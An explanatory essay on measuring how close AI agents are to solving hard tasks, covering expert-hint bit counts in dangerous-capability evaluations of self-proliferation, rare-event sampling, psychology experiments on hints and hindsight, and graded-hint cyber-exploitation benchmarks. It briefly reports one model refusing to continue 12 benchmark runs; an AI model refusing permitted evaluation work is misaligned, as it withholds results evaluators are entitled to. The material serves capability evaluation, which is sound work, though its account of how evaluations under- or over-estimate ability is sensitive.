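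Phuong and colleagues have one more fallback for a milestone that the model can't pass even with the expert's help. They take a solution written by a person and calculate the probability that the model would have produced exactly those actions, word by word. This always yields a number, but it covers only one wording of one solution. Suppose a model reaches an idea once in 1,000 tries (10 bits) and has a million equally likely ways to word it. Each wording then has a probability of one in a billion, so the fallback would give 30 bits. A long solution can be worded in vastly more ways, so its bit count would be much higher still. The model's unaided success rate must be at least as high as the calculated probability, and may be many orders of magnitude higher.

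The fallback probably explains the large totals in *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on a family of open models. For the ten self-proliferation tasks, *Gemma 2* lists the "expert bits required to solve all tasks" as 13,026 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 12,462 for Gemma 2 27B and 11,046 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 16 continuations, a choice can add at most 8.1 bits, so an expert would have to make more than 1,600 choices at that maximum to reach the largest total. As a probability, 13,026 bits is about one in 10^3,921. None of the models completed a single task, but those with lower totals passed more of the 45 milestones (16, 22 and 25, in the order above).

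### The method against a hundred plain runs

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that agents could solve often enough for repeated runs to give a good estimate of the success rate. Four were adapted from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for AI assistants. In one of these, the agent had to work out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon. Other tasks involved repairing a program or solving puzzles to find the way through a series of folders. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four. For each task, the researchers made 100 ordinary runs, grading only the final answer, and then three runs in which an expert chose among 16 continuations at every step.

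| Task | Solved in 100 plain runs | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Double then double | 96% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 95% | 5.5% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 0.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 1.7% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 5.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 1.7% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 0.0% |
| Agent script | 3% | 0.8% |

Every estimate is too low, by a factor of about 4 in the best case and over 400 in the worst. The method also ranks the tasks badly. It gives "agent script", which the agent solved in 3 of 100 attempts, a higher chance of success than "freon volume", which it solved in 91. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Højmark and colleagues trace the bias to the re-weighting factor and conclude that the method is unreliable for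 decisions about safety.

Three runs per task are few, and a different expert might have chosen differently, but neither problem is likely to push all ten estimates in the same direction. The test is less informative about crux steps, because plain repetition can only check tasks that agents solve fairly often. The hardest of these had a 3% success rate, and the method's estimate was closest on that task. The errors in the table therefore come mostly from overestimating the difficulty of easy steps, and the method remains untested on tasks where agents are missing a key idea.

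A later copy of the open-source tasks, *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, no longer includes the expert mode, only full runs and milestones. The maintainers say they removed the expert evaluations "because they were broken", which probably refers to the software.

### Counting useful continuations

In the same project, the researchers tried a correction they called the expert completion ratio. At each step, the expert counts how many of the sampled messages would make progress, and the agent continues from the best one. If eight out of ten would make progress, the step has a success rate of about 80%, and multiplying the rates for all steps gives an estimate for the task. This comes close to correctly accounting for the expert's help, and it works well for routine steps. The estimate for "double then double" was 98%, and the true rate was 96%. Most of the other estimates were still too low, but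 much closer than before. The estimate for "debugging program" rose from 5% to 30%, though the one for "freon volume" only reached 24%. The remaining bias may be partly because the method treats every message the expert rejects as a dead end, whereas real agents often recover from a poor step.

This method also fails at a crux step. If all ten messages are useless, the result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%, by the formula for runs without an event, and the expert has nothing to continue from.

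### Sampling methods that keep honest weights

Højmark and colleagues recommend rare-event methods from physics and statistics, including *weighted ensemble sampling*. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Suppose a model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 1/100, and at a checkpoint only one looks promising. The procedure replaces that answer with 50 copies, which split its weight and so get 1/5,000 each. It also keeps 50 of the other 99 answers, which together carry the remaining 99/100. The model then continues all 100. If five copies of the promising answer end in the rare event and nothing else does, the estimated probability of the event is 5/5,000, or 0.1%.

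Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the drafts are sorted at the checkpoints, though poor sorting makes the method less efficient. An expert could in principle do the sorting, and so steer the search without having to put a number on the help. Liu and colleagues instead used signals from inside the model. They tested the method on unsafe text, such as toxic stories, and it still needs to be tested on agent tasks.

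Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They adjust the model's weights until it produces the rare event often, then weight each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The events they studied included particular words or word pieces appearing in the output. When such an event had a probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed for the adjustment. They used small models (about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters) because checking the estimates takes so many samples.

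Yang and colleagues also describe how importance sampling goes wrong. If the altered model rarely takes a route that the original model takes, the few samples from that route get huge weights and the estimate becomes unstable. In most runs no such sample turns up, and the estimate is too low. An expert who recognises only one way to solve a problem would cause the same error.

Neither method makes it easy to estimate the probability of a sudden insight, because both need some signal that an unfinished attempt is getting closer. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal signal would be the probability that the attempt will end in the event, but before the first word that probability is the number they want to estimate. If an idea arrives without warning, the drafts that are about to contain it look like all the others, so weighted ensemble sampling can't single them out for copying.

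### Measuring what help is worth

Another approach is to give models different amounts of help and measure the effect. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues did this to predict how well large models would do on benchmarks where small models score close to zero. In one version they showed the model the first part of a worked solution, and in another the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. They fitted one curve to accuracy as a function of hint size and model size, then used it to estimate a large model's accuracy with no help. Across several families of models, the median error of these forecasts was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for the usual method, which fits a curve to unhinted scores alone.

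Researchers can calculate the value of a hint from the models' accuracy instead of guessing it. However, the smooth curves are averages over many problems. On a single problem with a crux step, accuracy would probably stay near zero until the visible part of the solution gave the idea away, and then jump. If the crux step comes halfway through the solution, the curve after that point looks the same whether the model finds the idea on its own once in ten tries or once in a million. The method also requires a reference solution, which testers will not have for an open problem.

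### One large charge or many small ones

If each step is assigned the correct number of bits, the total is another way of writing the unaided success rate, because bits add when probabilities multiply. The two invented five-step tasks in the first section both have a success rate of 1%, so both total 6.6 bits. The bits for each step are needed to tell which task a single hint would nearly solve. Task A, with its crux step, has 6.3 bits on step 3 and less than 0.1 on each of the others, while task B, with five moderately hard steps, has 1.3 bits on every step.

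With 16 continuations per step, and again assuming that rank and usefulness are unrelated, expert best-of-N would give task B a total of about 13 bits on average. This corresponds to a success rate of about one in 9,000, but the agent solves the task once in a hundred attempts. On task A, the list for step 3 would contain nothing useful in about 82% of runs, so the method would usually give no total.

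When none of the sampled continuations at a step is useful, a tester can still report a lower bound on the help the agent needs there. Sixteen useless continuations show, with 95% confidence, that the useful share is below 17%, so the step needs at least 2.5 bits of help. Three thousand useless ones would raise this bound to about 10 bits, and the tester can collect them without an expert if a program can recognise the crux step. A bound of at least 10 bits on one step is stronger evidence of inability than a total of 30 bits, because the total could come from thirty steps the agent would have taken anyway.

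## Experiments on people: hints, felt closeness and hindsight

Psychologists have measured the effect of hints since the 1930s, mostly with *insight problems*. These puzzles have a short solution that needs no special knowledge, but most people fail them because their first way of looking at the puzzle leads nowhere. The experiments usually include a group that works on the same puzzle without the hint, which makes it possible to roughly estimate the crux-finding rate. Claims that somebody "only needed one hint" lack this comparison.

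### A hint that people did not notice

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two ropes from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. He was most interested in one solution, which was to tie a pair of pliers to one rope, swing it like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against one rope, as if by accident, making it sway. Of his 61 participants, 24 thought of the pendulum without help, 23 thought of it after a hint, and 14 never did.

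PsyBlog's *Why Problem Solving Itself is a Puzzle, Even to Poincare and Picasso* reports that, in interviews afterwards, only about a third of the participants realised that the swinging rope had been a clue. Most told other, often inventive, stories about where the idea came from. Maier also tried twirling a weight on a cord, and people who saw this credited it with helping them, although it had helped nobody.

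A solver's own account of a hint is therefore poor evidence of whether it helped. Solvers can honestly report having solved a problem alone after a colleague glanced at the right page, or thank a colleague for a remark that did nothing. Testers can also record a run as unaided when it included a cue that neither they nor the solver noticed.

### Having the answer and not using it

The best-known experiments on hints use a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour and together destroy it.

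Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress where many roads meet. Mines under the roads will go off if a large force passes, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. In one experiment, 76% of the students who were told that the story might give them hints proposed the converging rays, compared with 8% of a group that had read no story.

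The next experiment tested whether students would use the fortress story unprompted. In a supposed memory test, 27 students memorised three stories, one of them about the fortress, and then tried the medical puzzle. Twelve also read a sentence saying that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them (92%) solved the puzzle. Of the 15 without that hint, three (20%) solved it. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well.

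The formula for the unaided success rate applies here if the crux step is "think of the fortress story." Students who had the step succeeded 92% of the time, and students who could not have had it succeeded about 8% of the time. An unaided rate of 20% then implies that about one student in seven thought of the story on their own. This fits the questionnaires, in which 12 of the 15 students said that using the stories had not occurred to them. Gick and Holyoak think that between one and three of the students noticed the connection.

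With only three stories to choose from, a student who picked one at random and tried to apply it would have had at least a 31% chance of success. Most did not try any of them. The hint that helped the other group so much is close to Polya's favourite question, "Do you know a related problem?", which a solver can learn to ask habitually. "They only needed a hint" was a fair description of these students, but it would not be fair for students who had never heard the fortress story, because the same hint would be useless to them.

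In a further experiment, students read only the one story, with no others to distract them. About 43% solved the puzzle unprompted, and 76% had solved it after the researchers suggested using the story. By the same arithmetic, about half of them thought of the story alone. The groups were small and the rise from 20% to 43% was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the other results. Pedone (2001) gives similar figures for Gick and Holyoak's experiments from 1980 and 1983. About 10% of people solved the puzzle without a story and 30% with one, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint to use the story. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the 1980 comparison and again found that students given the hint did significantly better.

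Researchers disagree about whether it helps to get stuck on a problem before seeing useful information. Gick and Holyoak had 20 students work on the medical puzzle for ten minutes before reading the story, and 35% then solved it unprompted, no better than the 41% of students who read the story first. Christensen and Schunn (2005) used several insight problems and compared each participant's success after a useful cue with the same person's usual success after an unrelated task. They found that people who had failed a problem picked up the cue without being prompted. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise from differences in ability, so their test may have detected an effect that Gick and Holyoak's groups were too small to show.

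The fortress story also led students to offer fewer other ideas. In the booklet experiment, those who read it offered 1.17 on average, against 2.12 in the group with no story. In the group with no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of the fortress group. If one of those ideas had been the best treatment, the hint would have made it harder to find.

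Students' own partial ideas could also mislead them. In another experiment Gick and Holyoak left out the general's solution and asked students to invent one. Twenty-four students had the general send small groups one after another down a single road, and ten of them went on to suggest spreading the radiation over time. This doesn't work, because the healthy tissue receives as much radiation as the tumour.

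### The nine-dot problem and the wrong crux step

In the nine-dot problem, people must connect nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, by drawing four straight lines without lifting the pen. In one solution, the first line starts at the top left dot and runs along the top row to one dot's distance past its end. The second runs diagonally back through the middle dot of the right column and the middle dot of the bottom row, to a point below the left column. The third runs up the left column to the start, and the fourth runs diagonally to the bottom right dot. Usually, fewer than 5% of students solve the problem within a few minutes.

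The traditional explanation is that people see a square and don't think of leaving it. Some writers trace the phrase "think outside the box" to this puzzle. Lateral Action, a blog about creativity, points out that most people never get to test the explanation. Whoever sets the puzzle shows them the answer and tells them their thinking was too limited, and they are so surprised by the answer that they believe it.

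Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba did test it, in 1981, by telling people to draw lines outside the square. Kershaw and Ohlsson report in *Training for Insight* that this instruction worked only when combined with hints that gave away part of the drawing, such as the starting point or the whole first line. Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022) note in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution* that participants did draw lines outside the square but still often failed.

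Leaving the square is therefore not the crux step of this puzzle. It is necessary, and it is the most surprising thing about the finished drawing, but it still leaves people far from the solution. One reason is that the hint enlarges the search. Once lines may leave the square, they can end almost anywhere on the paper, as Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich observe in *Insight and search in Katona's Five-Square problem*.

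Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne argue in *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations* that the nine-dot problem has several difficulties, so removing one should help a little but leave most people stuck. In their first experiment, 12 of 80 people solved it after practising on other dot puzzles that required turning at a point where there was no dot, compared with one of 80 whose practice puzzles never required such a turn. In the second, seven of 60 people solved it after learning the shape of the solution, either by joining numbered dots or by picking it out from other shapes, compared with one of 60 who had learned an irrelevant shape.

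Practising the turns therefore multiplied the success rate by 12, but 85% of the people who had practised still failed. Both numbers make sense for a puzzle with several hard steps, like task B in the first section. From the multiplier alone, a tester might conclude that the training had supplied the crux step, or from the failures alone that it had done almost nothing.

In a third experiment, Kershaw and colleagues combined all the training and told participants that the shape they had practised was the shape of the answer, and that they had to draw lines outside the dots and turn in empty space. This nearly gave away the solution, but only 40% of the 30 people who then tried the nine-dot problem solved it. Eighteen of the 30 drew lines outside the square, so at least six did so and still failed.

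Ormerod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they tested 40 people who said they had already solved the puzzle. Sixteen of them couldn't solve it again in two short attempts, and 13 of those 16 drew lines outside the square. Those 13 had apparently remembered the famous insight but forgotten the rest of the solution.

The researchers still disagree about what makes the rest so hard. Kershaw and Ohlsson emphasise people's reluctance to turn where there is no dot. Ormerod and colleagues think solvers get new ideas mainly by comparing their own failed attempts. They tested this with a version that allows only three lines, which must extend further beyond the dots and meet at sharper angles. If people's main trouble were a reluctance to draw such lines, this version should be harder, but 24 of 69 people solved it, compared with nine of 67 for the usual four-line version. Ormerod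 and colleagues suggest that the obvious attempts fail sooner with three lines, so people start looking for something new earlier. Of those who tried the three-line version first and then saw its solution, 42% went on to solve the usual puzzle. Starting with the usual puzzle brought no such benefit on the three-line version.

### Hints that work only together

Öllinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a stick puzzle. Sixteen sticks form five squares, and the solver has to move exactly three to leave four squares of the same size. People tend to keep the figure in one piece, but the solution splits it into two groups. One hint marked a stick to move, and the other a place where a stick should go. Participants had 15 minutes. Those in the hint groups got one hint after five minutes and the other after ten, in either order.

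Two groups got the same two hints in opposite orders. After one hint, neither group was reliably ahead of the group with no hints. After both, 28 of 41 people in one group and 31 of 42 in the other had solved the puzzle, compared with 18 of 42 without hints. A fourth group did the puzzle in reverse, starting from the four-square solution and moving three sticks to get back to five squares. All 42 people in this group succeeded almost at once.

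| Puzzle | Help | Solved without this help | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical puzzle, after memorising three stories | A sentence saying that one story may help | 20% | 92% |
| Nine dots | Practice at turning where there is no dot | 1% | 15% |
| Nine dots | Learning the shape of the solution | 2% | 12% |
| Nine dots and four variants | All the training combined, with an explanation | 16% | 59% |
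| Five squares | Both hints | 43% | 68% or 74%, depending on the order |

Graded hints, each more informative than the last, can separate these cases better than a single hint. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2014), in *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*, used them on the nine-dot problem. The least informative hint suggested a possible route, the next added the dot where lines meet, and the most informative also showed the non-dot points that the lines pass through. People given these hints solved the puzzle more often than people given none.

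Someone who picks out the crux step by reading a finished solution can choose the wrong one, as happened with the nine-dot problem, because the step that looks most original may not be the one that stops people. It is safer to give stuck solvers the suspected step and count how many finish.

### How close solvers feel

If solvers could sense when they were close to a solution, we could estimate the gap without running them many times. Janet Metcalfe tested this sense in the 1980s by asking people to rate how "warm" they were every 10 or 15 seconds while they worked, from 0 (far from the solution) to 10 (certain they had it). *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments* describes her finding with David Wiebe that ratings rose gradually before the answer on problems that take several routine steps, while on insight problems people tended to jump from cold straight to the solution.

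Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, also compared people's feeling that they would solve a problem with whether they did. The feeling predicted success on algebra problems but not on insight problems. So "I was nearly there" is reasonable evidence from someone working through a long calculation but weak evidence from someone waiting for an idea, who may feel far from the answer 15 seconds before finding it.

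Feeling "warm", or close to the answer, can even be a bad sign. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, cite Metcalfe's earlier finding that people often felt very warm just before giving a plausible but wrong answer.

Later studies support the original result only in part. Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, found that warmth rose more suddenly for riddles people solved with an "Aha!" experience than for those they solved without one. But Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, found no such difference among 51 people who watched 32 short videos of magic tricks. Warmth ratings were similar whether or not people said they had solved a trick by insight. The solutions they attributed to insight were more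 often correct, and they were more confident in them.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers sorted their data. Metcalfe and Wiebe chose in advance which problems counted as insight problems, while Hedne and colleagues let people classify each of their own solutions. Webb and colleagues asked about the "Aha!" feeling on many sorts of problem and, as their title suggests, don't think insight is limited to certain problems. One person may solve a problem through a sudden idea while another works it out step by step. The warmth findings therefore don't justify sorting tasks into those with and without a crux step, since a task may have one for only some solvers.

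### Judges who know the answer

The person who calls a hint small is usually an expert who already knows the solution, and psychologists have good evidence that knowing the answer distorts judgment. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and rate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while readers told that the British won gave it 57%. Each group told a different ending also rated that ending as more likely than the uninformed readers did. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the outcome didn't remove the effect.

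This *hindsight bias* is one of the better-replicated findings in psychology, although it is usually moderate. Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

In 1996, Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby studied a problem closer to that of hints by asking people to judge how hard anagrams would be for others. People who had read the answer words earlier in the session solved the anagrams faster, and then judged them easier for everyone else. They mistook the effect of their earlier reading for a property of the anagram. People who saw each anagram printed with its answer, and so had no experience of solving it, were worse at telling which anagrams others would find hard than people who had to solve them first.

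Experience has a similar effect. In 1999 Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of practice to predict how long beginners would take to do a task on a mobile phone. The experts predicted less than half the time the beginners took, and were less accurate than people with only moderate experience. Reminding the experts of the difficulties beginners face did little to correct their predictions.

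The error can be very large. For her 1990 doctoral thesis, Elizabeth Newton had people tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and predict how often a listener would name the song. The tappers predicted about half the time, but listeners named only three songs out of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and could not imagine hearing the taps without it.

An expert who has seen the solution and then says "I only told it to look at the symmetry" is in the tapper's position. The expert will tend to overestimate the crux-finding rate, and so think the solver is closer to unaided success than it is. In Newton's experiment the tappers' estimates were too high by a factor of 20, and hardly anyone has tested how far off judges are about ideas that a solver reaches once in a thousand attempts. This error is at least on the cautious side when the judge is assessing a dangerous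 ability, but it makes the product look better than it is when the judge works for the company announcing the model.

It would be better to collect the experts' opinions before they know the answer. Ten experts could read the problem and each write down the first five things they would suggest to someone who was stuck. A hint that appears on seven of the ten lists is probably general, while one that appears on none is probably revealing, however obvious it looks to the person who gave it. The lists still measure what experts would think of rather than what the solver would, but hindsight can't affect them.

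### From ten-minute puzzles to longer work

Most of these experiments tested students on puzzles that take minutes. Psychologists choose insight problems because the solutions are short, so one missing idea can be all that stops someone from solving them. In a month of engineering or research, much more of the difficulty lies in carrying out the plan, so a single hint would probably change the outcome less often than it did for the medical puzzle.

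Gick and Holyoak advise caution because they used one target problem and only a few stories. They are even less sure whether a story could help with problems solved in a series of separate steps. They cite an earlier study of puzzles about ferrying a group across a river, in which solving one version helped people with another of the same structure only when the researchers explained which elements corresponded. So telling people to use something they already know is not always enough, and on a longer problem they may also need help applying it.

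People who work on a problem for longer can also put it aside, read, talk to colleagues and come back, which they can't do in a laboratory. Christensen and Schunn's results suggest that an unsolved problem makes people readier to use what they then come across. Given a week, most students might find a step that only one in twelve finds in ten minutes. The short experiments probably underestimate how often a patient person would find the crux, just as a handful of attempts would underestimate it for a solver with a large budget.

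The findings about judges should carry over better. Judges misjudge how hard a task is for other people because of what they themselves know from hindsight or expertise, and this doesn't depend on how long the task takes. If anything, an expert on a long project has had more time to forget what it was like not to know.

Nearly all the percentages in these studies are averages over people. Like the averages over many problems in the second section, they don't show whether everyone has the same small chance of success or a few people would always succeed. Giving the same student a second attempt can't show which is true, because the student has already thought about the puzzle. A language model can attempt the same problem hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can measure a single solver's success rate with and without a hint.

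## Experiments on AI models given more and more information

Researchers usually use graded hints, running a model on the same tasks at several levels of information, from the task alone to something close to the solution. The tools, time limit and scoring should stay the same, so that any rise in the success rate comes from the added information.

Most of these experiments use known software flaws, because the people who fix a flaw leave behind a series of hints: the old code, a public description, a record of how the program crashed, and the repaired code. A computer can usually check whether the model succeeded. The levels of information also match real situations. An attacker who has only the program must find a *zero-day*, a flaw that its developers don't know about. An attacker who reads security announcements can use a *one-day*, a public flaw that some users have not yet fixed.

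### GPT-4 with and without a description

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They collected 15 known flaws in real software and gave ten language models tools such as a terminal and a web browser. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exploited none even with the descriptions.

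GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws with the description and 7% without it, where a flaw counts as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. In a single attempt with the description, GPT-4 succeeded 40% of the time. Five failures on one flaw are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 45% per attempt. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far GPT-4 was from exploiting the 14 flaws it failed on without the description.

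Fang and colleagues also checked how often GPT-4 identified the right flaw without the description. It did so at least once in five attempts for five of the 15 flaws, but it exploited only one of those five. They conclude that the agent is much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. For these five, though, the crux-finding rate may have been fairly high. If GPT-4 identified each of them in just one attempt out of five, and then succeeded 40% of the time, it would have exploited about two, which is close to the actual result of one. A patient attacker can make up for a crux-finding rate of one in five by making repeated attempts over an afternoon. The other ten flaws may have been much harder to find.

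The unaided agent also hardly searched. It averaged 21.3 actions per run, compared with 24.3 when it had the description, although it had more to do. The researchers suspect that the limit on how much text the model could hold at once cut its search short.

### A tutor for programming problems

In the same month, *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested hints on 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a contest for school students. GPT-4 solved 8.7% of them in one attempt. The paper's best method raised this to 20.2% by letting GPT-4 look up similar problems and revise its program after a failed test.

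They then chose 15 problems that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 had solved with any method, 13 of them from the easiest tier. A person with the solutions read each model's programs and commented on them. This person could make general remarks, such as that the model was using the wrong algorithm, but could not suggest specific fixes. With this feedback, GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems and GPT-3.5 solved none. Shi and colleagues take this to show that when two models fail the same problem, one may be "one correction away" from solving it while the other misunderstands it completely.

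Some of the hints support that reading better than others. On one problem, GPT-4 found the right strategy after the tutor told it not to use dynamic programming, the standard method it had chosen. A short script could do nearly the same by forbidding whatever method had just failed. On another problem, the tutor asked whether the model could use the existing order of the cows to calculate the number of steps directly. That question contains most of the idea behind the solution, and only someone who knew the solution would have thought to ask it.

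Even the tutor's vague remarks gave GPT-4 information it lacked when working alone. A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but not whether to repair it or start again with another method. The tutor knew which to do, and so could keep GPT-4 from using its remaining tries on a hopeless approach.

GPT-3.5 responded to the tutor's remarks with unrelated fixes, so its failures with the tutor are weak evidence of what it could do alone.

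### What later models do on both kinds of task

Later models solve most of the olympiad problems without a tutor. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of AI agents, GPT-5 solved 69.7% of the benchmark, o4-mini 58.0% and Claude Opus 4.1 51.5%. They could look up similar problems and textbook chapters, as GPT-4 had done when it scored 12.5%. This fits the idea that many of GPT-4's failures were near misses. A stricter test would be whether later models solved the problems that GPT-4 had solved with the tutor sooner than other problems of the same tier.

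Open-weight models have also improved a great deal at working with known flaws. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, ran twelve configurations of the Qwen models on a single graphics card, giving each three runs at ten tasks. Given a description of a flaw, the models had to write an input that made the program crash, which is easier than writing the full exploits that Fang and colleagues asked for. Every configuration, even the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, solved most of the six easier tasks. The best configuration succeeded in 21 of its 30 runs.

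In almost every run the researchers examined, including the failures, the model named the right function and gave the right hypothesis about the flaw. In the successful runs, it also turned that hypothesis into a working input. So the description had removed the hard step of finding the flaw, but the hard step of constructing the input remained.

### More information about the same flaw

The ten tasks in that study come from a much larger benchmark that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built from 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent has to write an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. There are four levels of information:

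- Level 0 gives only the old code.
- Level 1 adds a written description of the flaw.
- Level 2 adds a record of which functions and lines the program was running when it crashed.
- Level 3 adds the repair and the repaired code.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the tasks at level 0, about 9.4% at level 1, and a much higher share at levels 2 and 3. The descriptions have a median length of only 24 words, but they are revealing hints because they give the rough location, type and cause of a flaw in a program that typically has nearly 400,000 lines. GPT-4.1 still failed on about nine tasks in ten with the description, so finding the flaw was not the only hard step for this model on most tasks. It had particular trouble with long inputs, and about two thirds of the flaws need an input of more than 100 bytes.

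Thinking longer raised the success rate of GPT-5, a more capable model, by about the same factor as the description did for GPT-4.1. On a sample of 300 tasks at level 1, GPT-5's success rate nearly tripled, from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with a lot of it.

Models may also have seen some of the hints in training. Public reports of older flaws could have been in GPT-4.1's data, so its "level 0" runs on those flaws may not have been unaided. Wang and colleagues therefore looked separately at 142 flaws that became public after the training data ended. GPT-4.1 reproduced five of them without a description and eight with one. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

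*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Organisations had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485 for these flaws. The information given to the agents ranged from none, through the general category of weakness, to the details of one specific flaw. Agents did better the more information they had. Given up to three attempts, OpenAI's Codex CLI running the model o3 succeeded on 12.5% of the flaws with no information and on 47.5% with full details. Another agent reached 67.5% with full details.

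The two ends of that scale differ in more than information. An agent with no information can succeed by exploiting any flaw the benchmark lists for a system, and some systems have several. An informed agent has to exploit the one named flaw, and it also gets a script that checks whether it has done so. The jump from 12.5% to 47.5% therefore reflects the narrower target and the better checker as well as the hint.

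### Finding the level that brings the gain

If each level adds one kind of information, the level at which success jumps should show where the solver was stuck. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) is the clearest example. Its web track has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. In its network track, an agent starts outside one of eight simulated company networks and tries to take over as many computers as it can. The networks contain 156 computers in all.

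On the web track, the agent starts with only the application's address. Level 1 adds which pages have flaws, and level 2 adds the type of each flaw. On the network track, the agent starts with only the entry points. Level 1 adds a map of the network, and level 2 adds specific weaknesses on particular computers. The researchers ran six systems three times at each level. The table shows the average success rate in percent, excluding 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue.

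| System | Web: address only | Web: faulty pages | Web: type of flaw | Network: entry points only | Network: map | Network: named weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
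| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5.5's success rate on the web track doubled when it was told which pages had flaws, and rose by less than one more point when it was also told the type of flaw. Inside the networks, the map added less than one point, while the named weaknesses added 14 points. The other systems mostly show the same pattern, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained nearly as much from being told the type of flaw as from being told the page.

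On the web track, then, the crux step is usually finding the faulty page. A separate analysis without hints supports this. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away from an application's starting address, but only 11% of those six away.

In the network track, the map shows how the networks connect but not which computers are weak, so it is less help in finding them than it sounds. Only 43 of the 156 computers have a part in the intended attack, and the rest are decoys. Liu and colleagues saw agents waste much of their effort on computers with no usable weakness. In both tracks, the hint that helped picked out the faulty place from many sound ones, as AISLE did when it showed small models the relevant code.

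This reading needs caution for two reasons. Level 2 on the network track supplies both the computer and its weakness, so these results don't show which mattered more. Each level also includes the previous level's hints. The type of flaw added little once the agent knew the page, but it might have helped an agent that was still looking by narrowing down which pages to try. Testing the hints in both orders, as Öllinger and colleagues did with their stick puzzle, would settle this.

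The experiment also shows how much an agent can gain just by trying again. GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of the web tasks in an average unaided run, but 28.2% in at least one of three runs. The two extra unaided runs gave three quarters of the improvement that came from naming the faulty pages. On the tasks inside the networks, it solved 43.9% in at least one of three unaided runs, compared with 46.3% in one run with every hint. Averaged over all the tasks, these hints helped only about as much as two or three extra attempts.

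### Easier flaws than the intended one

A hint can also lower the success rate. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 40 critical flaws in web applications. An agent succeeded if it caused any one of eight kinds of damage, such as reading a secret table or logging in as the administrator. Within five attempts, agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without a description of the flaw and up to 25% with one.

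One of the agents, AutoGPT, did better without the description. The researchers read its logs and found that, without a description, it had discovered easier flaws than the ones described. In one case, the official description of a payroll program was about the page for payroll items, but AutoGPT got in through the login form. Agents tend to try the login form first because it gives access to the rest of the program.

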